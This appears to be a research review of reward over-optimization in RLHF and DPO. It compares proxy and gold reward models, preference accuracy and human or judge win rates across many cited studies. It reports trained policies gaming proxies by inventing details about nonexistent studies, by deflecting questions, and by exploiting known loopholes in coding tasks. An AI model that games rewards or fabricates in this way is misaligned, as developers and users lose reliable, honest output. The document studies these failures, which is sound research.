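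Because the index covers the whole run, it can understate how little of the late proxy gain was real. Suppose the gold gain levels off at 1.2 when the proxy gain is 1.5, and the proxy gain then climbs to 2.0. The index rises only from 0.2 to 0.4, although none of the last 0.5 of proxy gain was real. Something similar happened in one of the runs that paired the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. The gold reward stopped rising at step 370, and the index was 0.07 after 50 steps and 0.39 after 600.

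Wang and colleagues tested what the policies had learned by asking each one 300 factual questions and 300 questions about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and novels. An honest answer to the second kind is that the model can't verify the item.

| Policy | Proxy | Final capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
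|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | none (before training) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered nearly everything and made up details about things that don't exist. Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies had an accuracy of 0.798, so a developer couldn't have used accuracy to predict which behavior would result. The capture index wouldn't have helped either, since it differs far less between the two proxies than between the two policies.

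The models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before this training, so the training accounts for only part of the final rate of 97% to 100%. The Llama proxy changed behaviour much more. On a test that used only nonexistent things, that change would have looked like a large gain in honesty, but the policy that left 98% of factual questions unanswered got only 2% of them right.

The proxies' scores partly explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy scored the two equally on the Qwen model's responses, and after training it favoured deflection. The gold reward was 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations lower for invented details, but the prompts Wang and colleagues used to track it rarely contained false premises, so the average hardly reflected this penalty.

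The average gold reward levelled off, ending within 0.1 standard deviations of its peak in every combination. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs. The evidence for this is thin. One exploratory run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of the main runs. Gold reward does not always level off in recent work. In the 2026 experiments on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*, which took the proxy reward from a list of grading criteria, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

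Accuracy also changes during training, and it can change faster for one proxy than for another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared proxies with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on a summarization task. They began with similar accuracy, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster as the policy's responses changed.

A more accurate proxy can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained models to write stories, using language models as judges in place of ordinary reward models. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

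Training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2% of pairs. The policy that learned from the trained judge rose to a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, and then fell to 501. At that step, the policy that learned from the untrained judge was rated 542. The first policy would have been far ahead if it had been stopped at its peak, so the ranking of the two judges depends on when policy training ends.

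### Can a reward model stand in for true quality?

All of these results depend on a gold model that can itself be wrong. If the gold model and the proxy share a bias, such as one towards long answers, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores. Padding is then counted as real improvement, and over-optimization looks milder than it is. Errors found only in the gold model have the opposite effect, since they may lower the score of a real improvement.

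The risk of shared errors is high in Wang and colleagues' experiment because both gold models come from the Qwen and Llama families, like the two proxies. Wang and colleagues checked the gold reward against judges from other model families. Two Gemma 4 models agreed with it on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, but it often picked the same position again when the two responses were swapped. Counting those cases as half agreement lowers its figure to about 79%. For comparison, the two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs.

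These checks make it unlikely that the gold reward is mostly a quirk of two model families. They can't rule out a fault common to language models, such as a bias toward confident prose. Policies also learned opposite habits from two proxies that each agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of pairs, so agreement on 86% of pairs in these checks doesn't show that the gold reward is reliable on the responses a policy will learn to write.

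The findings about invented details and unanswered questions are more reliable than the capture index because they don't depend on the gold reward. The experimenters knew that the studies and laws did not exist, and they gave that fact to the Gemma judge that labelled the answers. They checked 50 labels by hand and found one borderline error.

The objection is stronger against Raychev and colleagues. Their gold judge was a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained by the same method as the verdict-only judges that ranked highest, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but that is weak evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily optimized model. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive, and Raychev and colleagues don't present their ranking as a finding about human taste.

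Even a gold model without shared blind spots would be easier to learn from than people are. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that model-based evaluations are more consistent than human preferences and calls for tests in real settings. Gao and colleagues noted a deeper limit at the outset, which is that their simulation covers the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

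### Predicting a proxy's failure before training

Testing how well a proxy withstands optimization would take much less compute if it didn't require training a policy. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried testing this without training one. They used a stronger language model, Claude Opus, as the "expert" and treated its scores as true quality.

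They sample several responses per prompt from the untrained policy, score them with both the proxy and the expert, and subtract each scorer's average for the prompt. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences and average it over prompts. The reasoning is that a small step of reinforcement learning makes each response more or less likely in proportion to how far its proxy score is above or below average. If responses with above-average proxy scores also tend to have above-average expert scores, the step should raise the expert score.

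The correlation took about 1,000 expert-scored responses to measure cleanly, and it was useful but not reliable. Among proxies built in the same way, those with a higher correlation usually led to better policies. This pattern did not hold across different kinds of proxy. Some proxies that had seen example gradings had high correlations, but policies over-optimized against them sooner than against proxies with written grading guidelines. In some later rounds, the expert score fell even though the correlation was positive. The reasoning behind the measure applies only to a small training step, and the correlation drops as training goes on.

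*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the gold gain that the ideal policy would achieve with a given proxy and KL penalty. The formula reweights responses from the untrained model by their proxy scores, as Wahi did with five outputs, and subtracts their plain average gold score from the weighted average.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose choosing between proxies this way, but they didn't test whether the method picks the right proxy. In their experiments, policies trained with reinforcement learning or DPO fell well short of the ideal policy, so the prediction may not match what training produces. The estimate also gets less precise as the penalty weakens, because it then depends on a few high-scoring samples. A response too rare to appear in the sample contributes nothing to the estimate, even if the trained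 policy will produce it most of the time.

Wang and colleagues' results show that a method of this kind can mislead. On the untrained Llama model's responses, the Llama proxy scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. This suggested that training would increase invention, but after training against this proxy, the Llama policy invented details in 30% of cases, down from 95%. The estimate was rough because the untrained model gave few honest answers to compare with. The trained policy also often deflected, which it had seldom done before.

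Small training runs may predict cheating better than samples from an untrained model do. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming tasks with known loopholes that let a model get full reward without solving the problem. They fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would exploit a loophole in at least half of its attempts. The typical prediction was off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5%. How often a model cheated before training did not determine when cheating became that frequent. Deng and colleagues could count the cheating because they knew the loopholes and had detectors for them, but a developer has no detector for a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

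## Training runs followed over time

Preference accuracy is easy to track during training because the pairs already exist. To see whether quality rises with accuracy, researchers save copies of the model as it trains, called checkpoints, and measure each one's win rate, usually with a language model as the judge.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate in the same run

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They trained each model three times with different random seeds. For 1,000 of the training pairs, they recorded whether the model gave the chosen response the higher raw probability before and during training.

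As Pythia 2.8B trained, the loss kept falling and the margin kept growing, except on pairs it came to rank wrongly. When the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped. Pythia's ranking accuracy on this data is about 47% without preference training, so flipping a tenth of the wrong pairs could add only about five points. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. This fits the theoretical formula, in which a pair may need a very large margin before its order changes.

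The researchers then followed Pythia's win rate over one pass through the data (one epoch). GPT-4 compared 500 of Pythia's responses to training prompts with the reference model's. Early in the run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

The loss was still falling at that point on both training and held-out pairs. Developers often stop training when the held-out loss stops improving, but here they would have trained past the best checkpoint by following that rule.

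Chen and colleagues also changed how strongly the reference model affects training. They multiplied the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, c, by a constant γ:

$$m_\gamma = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} + \gamma c\right)$$

A higher γ gives the reference model more influence, and ordinary DPO has γ = 1. For a pair with c = 20 and a beta of 0.1, the margin needed to rank the responses correctly is 0 when γ is 0, 2 when γ is 1, and 4 when γ is 2. Among models trained with nine values of γ between 0 and 2, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only for those with a γ of at least 1.25.

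This is better evidence than a single run because the researchers varied γ instead of only observing. But γ changes the training objective as well as how far the model moves, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the general writing ability a model gets from its original training. They used one dataset and tracked ranking accuracy, which isn't the accuracy in a training log.

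### Preference accuracy across methods and model sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured preference accuracy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. For a margin m, the loss is −log σ(m) in DPO, max(0, 1 − m) in SLiC and (m − 1)² in IPO.

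| Margin | DPO loss | SLiC loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |

A larger margin always lowers the DPO loss. Once the margin is above 1, increasing it further doesn't change the SLiC loss and raises the IPO loss. The 63 runs covered seven values of beta for each method and model size. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

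Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between preference accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size. Larger models fitted the labels better and also wrote better summaries, while models of the same size showed no visible relationship between accuracy and win rate. Training loss did not predict win rate any better than preference accuracy did.

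Model size could create a correlation between accuracy and win rate. Suppose every 1B model has an accuracy near 60% and a win rate near 30%, while every 6.9B model has an accuracy near 70% and a win rate near 50%. Win rate would rise with accuracy across all the models, but accuracy would not help a developer choose between two checkpoints of the same model, which is the choice developers usually face.

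The null result doesn't rule out a modest relationship, which noise could have hidden, though a strong one should have been visible across 63 runs. All the evaluations used the same 256 held-out prompts, and a win rate near 50% on that many prompts has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Accuracy measured on 256 pairs is just as uncertain.

Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates at four intermediate checkpoints and for the final model. When beta was small, so that the model could move far from the reference, most runs reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the data or less. Their win rates then fell as the KL divergence grew.

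Noise alone can make a win rate seem to peak and decline. If the true win rate stays at 50% throughout, the best of five checkpoints will still be 3.6 points above the last one on average, assuming independent errors on 256 prompts each. A small decline in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real one. But if noise were the only cause, the best checkpoint would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the run, and here it tended to come early. Rafailov and colleagues also found declining win rates at high KL divergence with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

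The 1B models began to decline almost immediately and moved further from the reference model than larger models did with the same settings. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. So over-optimization is not inevitable, but the small models that a small-scale experiment would use seem especially prone to it.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

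### When a falling chosen reward is normal

Tang's advice, to watch whether the chosen response's implicit reward stays positive, doesn't carry over to these runs. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned every model on summaries before DPO, so the reference model already wrote much as the chosen responses do. If the chosen responses came exactly from the reference model's distribution, their average implicit reward would be

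$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the model changes, whether the model gets better or worse. In the experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen reward fell, and declined only once it had fallen further.

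Tang compared 16 DPO configurations of an agent that handles customer-service tasks with software tools. One improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01, while a third lost abilities on airline and retail tasks. In these runs, a negative chosen reward meant the model had become less likely to take a correct action. A tool call often has only one correct form, whereas a Reddit post has many good summaries, so losing probability on the chosen response is probably a worse sign for an agent than for a summarizer.

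Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in win rate to probability moving to responses outside the data, which the loss permits. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on a tree of choices with a single preference pair, and some paths that appeared nowhere in the data gained substantial probability. When they repeated the DPO run three more times, the probability ended up on different paths. Two runs on the same labels can therefore produce different models, so a single run followed over time may not be typical.

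### Accuracy that rises past the best win rate

He and colleagues found that preference accuracy and win rate diverged more clearly in a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and then trained it with DPO on the pairs. They measured preference accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs, and measured win rate by having GPT-5.2 compare 1,000 of each model's responses with the reference model's. As the KL divergence from the reference model increased, accuracy kept rising, while the win rate peaked and then declined.

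The points on the curve appear to be separate models, although the curve looks like one run followed over time. The appendix lists six betas for DPO, from 0.001 to 0.5, and describes each point in the matching comparison as a different regularization setting. If so, the result is that a small beta can produce a model with higher accuracy but worse responses than a larger beta does. That matters to anyone who tunes beta by accuracy, but it doesn't show that a given run will get worse if it continues.

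In their cost comparison, He and colleagues report win rates over time for a DPO run. The win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. With 1,000 responses, a 0.3-point difference is well within the noise, so this run shows no real decline.

They also tested the implicit reward on responses the model had just written. At five points in an epoch, they sampled two new responses to each of 1,000 prompts and checked whether the one with the higher implicit reward was also the one GPT-5.2 preferred.

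| Share of the epoch completed | Agreement with GPT-5.2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.3% | 57.2–63.3% |
| 40% | 55.9% | 52.8–58.9% |
| 60% | 55.6% | 52.5–58.7% |
| 80% | 54.4% | 51.3–57.5% |
| 100% | 54.6% | 51.5–57.7% |

By the end, the implicit reward ranked the model's own responses only slightly better than chance (50%). An implicit reward can evidently be highly accurate on old pairs but poor at judging which new responses are better. Part of the drop may have occurred because training made the model's responses more alike, which would make them harder for any scorer to rank. He et al. don't specify whether this run used plain DPO or their own method, Ultra-DPO, which adds training on the model's new responses.

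Preference accuracy can also stop rising while the model is still improving. When He and colleagues trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the data, accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but the win rate kept improving well beyond that. A developer who stopped collecting labels when accuracy levelled off would have ended up with a worse model.

In the paper's reinforcement-learning experiment, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested. The experiment used GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to each prompt and favours those above the group's average.

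The two comparisons differ slightly because the reward model scored new responses, while DPO's accuracy was measured on old ones. GRPO might also have declined if He and colleagues had optimized it further, as Gao and colleagues' policies did. At similar, small KL divergences, DPO had higher win rates than GRPO.

He and colleagues measured preference accuracy on held-out human labels for the methods that train on new responses. Accuracy eventually fell below 50% at high KL divergence. They take this as a sign that the models were exploiting the reward model. It could also mean that changes in the probability of old responses are of little use for judging a model that now writes quite different ones.

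Rising accuracy alone implies neither improvement nor harm, and sometimes accuracy and quality rise together. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of large models, describes two stages of DPO in which both accuracy and margin increased. The final model earned higher rewards than the starting model on every group of held-out tasks, whether it had one attempt or several. This comparison covers only the first and last models, so a checkpoint in between might have been better than the final one.

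### Five small models judged by people

The studies by Chen, Rafailov and He and their colleagues used language models as judges. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (2026) used people. Prolific sells access to human raters and advertises them to AI developers on its page *Human feedback for responsible AI*. Bhatia's *Post-training an LLM with human data* (2026) explains how to collect DPO data through the company's software. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in finding that automatic metrics fall short, but it has published the individual judgments, so others can check them.

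A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly edited a DPO training script to raise preference accuracy on held-out pairs. The script trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, on UltraFeedback preference data. Of 50 experiments lasting about ten minutes each, 45 ran properly. Prolific kept two of the recipes, the default (A) and the agent's final choice (B).

A researcher then asked the same AI model to review the experiments and propose something new. It suggested using only pairs with a large gap between their labelled scores. It also suggested LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those. A number called the rank determines how many weights are added. These changes produced recipe C, with rank 32, and recipe D, with rank 64.

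Next, 305 people made 1,507 comparisons among the four trained models and the untrained one. The models responded to 50 everyday prompts, and about three people judged each pair of responses. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Model | Preference accuracy | Win rate over the untrained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 (by definition) | – | – |
| A: default DPO | 0.464 | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0% |
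| B: agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8% |
| C: LoRA rank 32, filtered pairs | 0.628 | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2% |
| D: LoRA rank 64, filtered pairs | 0.648 | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9% |

Prolific concludes that accuracy broadly agrees with people's preferences, but not among the top models, where D has the highest accuracy and people prefer C. It also finds that A and B have lower accuracy than the untrained model, although people slightly prefer them to it.

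The most serious problem is that the accuracies and the win rates seem to come from different models. The accuracies for A and B come from the ten-minute experiments. Before the human evaluation, Prolific retrained every recipe on the full data for about an hour, and it doesn't report accuracies for the retrained models. Accuracy could have changed a great deal during the retraining, so A and B might well have been above 0.5 when people judged their responses.

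It is unclear which version of B people saw. According to the article, the experiment that scored 0.492 used apo_zero, a variant of the DPO loss. Prolific's fuller account, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, lists other settings for B and doesn't mention apo_zero.

The disagreement at the bottom would be doubtful even if the models matched. Every untrained model scores 0.5, so A's score of 0.464 doesn't mean that it writes worse responses than the untrained model. The human results for A and B are also both compatible with no change.

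For the four trained recipes, Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between accuracy and people's overall ranking. With n items, if d is the difference between an item's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The recipes rank D, C, B, A by accuracy, while people rank them C, D, B, A. Only C and D differ, each by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With only four recipes, this is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 24 possible orderings, one matches the accuracy ranking exactly and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance in 4 of 24 cases, or 17% of the time.

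The evidence for the claimed reversal at the top is even weaker. Prolific's fuller account describes C and D as "statistically separable by humans", but its own results contradict this. In direct comparisons, people very slightly favoured D, the model with the higher accuracy, choosing it 62 times and C 57 times, with 31 ties. Excluding ties, D's win rate was 52.1%, with an interval from 43.2% to 60.9%, which includes 50%.

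C comes first in the overall ranking only because it did better than D against the other models. Prolific fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all ten comparisons, which gave C a strength of 1.173 and D a strength of 1.113. These strengths imply that C would beat D 51.3% of the time, which an experiment of this size can't distinguish from an even split.

The difference in accuracy between C and D is also small, at 0.020. The agent's search gives some idea of how much accuracy could vary between runs. One experiment reached 0.508, and a later attempt to recover that result scored 0.454 when training became unstable. Prolific trained each recipe only once, and the difference between C and D might change sign if it repeated the training.

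Prolific's summary largely omits another mismatch between accuracy and human preference, this one involving B. C's accuracy was 0.136 higher than B's, yet C won only 51.2% of their direct comparisons. D's accuracy was 0.156 higher than B's, yet D won only 46.4% of its comparisons with B. The intervals for both win rates include 50%. Prolific calls the step from B to C clearly visible to people because C beat the untrained model by more than B did, but people who saw B and C side by side had no clear preference.

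Prolific attributes the supposed reversal to the source of the labels. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so high accuracy may partly reflect a preference for long, heavily structured answers. That bias is plausible, but these results barely support the explanation. The higher-accuracy model's response was 1.39 times as long as the other one where people preferred it, and only 1.23 times as long where they preferred the other. In their comments, people praised detail and structure more often than brevity.

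Preference accuracy can't detect some faults that are visible in individual responses. When asked for a haiku about autumn, D wrote more than twenty lines and kept repeating the same verses. All three raters preferred B's three-line poem.

The study establishes that people preferred C to the untrained model. This is the only one of the ten comparisons that remains statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. D's lead over the untrained model is less certain than Prolific's word "decisive" suggests. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if several people's ratings of the same two responses were independent. C changed both the training data and the method, so the study can't show which change helped.

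### Distance from the reference model

In a typical DPO run, the margin and the distance from the reference model grow together, and accuracy often grows with them. If quality also changes with distance, accuracy and quality will be correlated even if neither affects the other, and the correlation will depend on when the experimenter stops. Suppose accuracy rises steadily with distance and the win rate peaks halfway through the run. The two will be positively correlated up to the peak and negatively correlated after it.

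| Distance from the reference model | Preference accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 66% |
| 3 | 59% | 68% |
| 4 | 62% | 66% |
| 5 | 65% | 60% |
| 6 | 68% | 50% |

The correlation between accuracy and win rate is +0.96 over the first four checkpoints, −0.96 over the last four, and zero over the whole run. Depending on which checkpoints they used, experimenters could report that accuracy is an excellent guide, a harmful one, or a useless one. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, with a positive correlation near the reference model and a negative one further away.

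Response length can also grow throughout a run. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO that corrects for length, and its win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Length therefore can't be the whole reason for the decline.

KL divergence measures how far a model moves in training, but the model's quality also depends on where it moves. In one comparison by He and colleagues, DPO had a KL divergence of 16.9 and a win rate of 84.9%. Ultra-DPO moved much further, to 46.8, and had a higher win rate of 87.8%. DICE, which makes new training pairs by ranking the model's responses with its own implicit reward, moved furthest, to 61.6, but had the lowest win rate of the three, at 82.9%.

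Following a training run with enough prompts and a trustworthy judge can show that quality has peaked and roughly when. This isn't enough to show that bad labels caused the decline, because quality can also fall when the labels are as good as human raters can make them. To show that the labels are responsible, an experimenter has to compare runs trained on different labels, and should compare them at the same distance from the reference model.

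Comparing models trained on good and bad labels after the same number of steps can give the wrong answer about which labels are better. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipped labels seemed to act much like a shorter training run. If so, the model trained on good labels would be further from the reference model after equal training. If it had already passed its peak while the other model was still improving, the bad labels would appear better.

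## Comparisons across reward models

Researchers have to compare several training signals to find out which labels to trust. Reward models are convenient for this because researchers can measure each one's accuracy before any language model learns from it. They test several reward models on the same labelled pairs, then use each one to train a copy of the same language model or to pick the best of n responses. Finally, they correlate the reward models' accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies.

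Reward model accuracy and the accuracy in a DPO log are both the share of ready-made response pairs in which the response labelled as preferred scores higher, though in DPO the model being trained does the scoring. If one turns out to be a poor guide to quality, that is a reason to be wary of the other.

### The first comparisons

An early result suggested that too much accuracy does harm. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older and fairly small language model, to give long answers to factual questions. They used reward models saved at different points in their training, with accuracies from 0.44 to 0.70 for completeness, 0.49 to 0.69 for relevance and 0.64 to 0.77 for factuality. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

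The judges were other reward models, though, and their accuracies of 70.9%, 69.6% and 77.8% were hardly better than those of the best models under test. A policy could have scored well by sharing its judge's mistakes. Looking for the single best policy also makes a "paradox" likely. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of 20 reward models would produce the best policy only one time in 20.

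Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the measure of true quality for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. However, reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

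That variation wouldn't exist if reward models only made random errors. As in the earlier example with normally distributed noise, a fixed share of any gain in proxy score would then be real. If the proxy orders a proportion a of random pairs correctly, the real share is

$$s = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

This gives 35% at an accuracy of 70%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. Wen and colleagues plotted this relationship and found outliers. For some combinations the gold score held steady as optimization went on, while for others with similar accuracy it clearly fell. This should have been an easy case, because random flips make reward models differ mainly in noise. Reward models from different developers can also differ in their biases, like the two equally accurate proxies whose policies learned opposite habits.

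Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to at most 0.69. Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model didn't reliably help.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve a reward model by making it larger and by training it on a bigger mixture of preference data. They measured its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

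| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Grade-school maths after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback only | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback only | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest overall average. Ivison and colleagues conclude that better reward models helped mathematics and made little difference elsewhere. The mathematics gain came from only one of the three improved models, since the two trained on the mixture did slightly worse there than the small original. However, the 70B mixture model raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.1% to 31.6%. With four reward models and an overall spread of 1.2 points, the ranking is weak evidence.

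### Many accuracies, nearly equal policies

Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models, using 113 to choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They also trained with PPO, using 17 reward models. Every run started from the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model that Geng and colleagues used, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

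| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Not matched | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

A reward model is "matched" here if it was built on a model from the same lineage as the policy and its training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. Of the nine reward models that were both sound and matched, eight scored between 55.5 and 68.5, and their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The ninth scored 49.8, but its policy averaged 60.2, higher than five of the other eight policies.

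Most of that 1.2-point spread could be chance. Two of the nine reward models have the same listed training settings, yet their policies averaged 59.5 and 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points. A straight line fitted to all nine has a slope with a 95% interval of −0.7 to +0.4 policy points for every ten points of RewardBench 2 score. Higher accuracy may still have helped, but not by much.

Accuracy did identify the broken reward models. The one with an accuracy of 6.1, far below chance, had evidently learned to prefer bad answers, and it lowered its policy's score to 38.0. The one with an accuracy of 22.1 left its policy's score almost unchanged, at 54.2.

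Among the sound reward models, matching the policy's starting model mattered much more than accuracy. Of those trained on the Tülu preference data for one epoch at the same learning rate, the one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.5 and gave a policy average of 56.4. The two built on the policy's own starting model scored lower, at 60.0 and 58.9, but gave higher policy averages of 59.5 and 60.3. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among finished responses, but the one with the highest score of all raised its policy from 54.1 to only 54.5.

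Malik and colleagues don't establish why this happens. They found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which may partly explain it, and that a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. A late collapse can't explain it, because they report the best checkpoint from each run. However, this also means their results wouldn't show whether some of the nine similar policies would have declined sooner than others.

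The correlation between accuracy and policy quality in the published scores depends heavily on which of the 17 reward models are included.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and matched | 9 | −0.26 |
| The same, plus those trained on flipped labels | 12 | +0.88 |
| All | 17 | +0.72 |
| All except those trained on flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 |

Including three deliberately broken reward models in a comparison can turn a weak negative correlation between preference accuracy and model quality into a strong positive one. A high correlation in a study that includes broken models may therefore mean only that accuracy distinguishes working reward models from broken ones. A developer choosing between two working reward models needs the correlation calculated from working models alone.

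### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasoning before naming the better response, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its written reason is that the reply has bullet points.

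To measure how often reward models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, one study had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each label and then decide whether a reward model's reasons matched them. Its stricter score, fidelity, is the share of pairs with both the right verdict and matching reasons. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, Qwen3-14B and a specialized reward model, RRM-32B, had label accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7%, but the reasons didn't match for 40.0% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM's. When each model was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on the benchmarks while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

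Across all the reward models tested, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with policy performance, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.95. Results with two other benchmarks were similar.

One run, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast between the published correlations of 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity. Lai and colleagues print exact averages for six of the other policies, and across those six the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Adding RRM-32B with a policy average of about 54.8 reproduces the published figures. With so few policies, both accuracy correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.9 for the 0.37 and about 0 to 0.98 for the 0.81.

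The collapse still supports checking reasons, because a developer would want to know about such a failure beforehand and label accuracy didn't predict it. Training results also provide some evidence. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B only to get the verdicts right, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the model only when its reasons matched too gave 76.3% accuracy and a mismatched share of 29.2%. It also produced the best policy, with an average score of 61.7 compared with 59.4.

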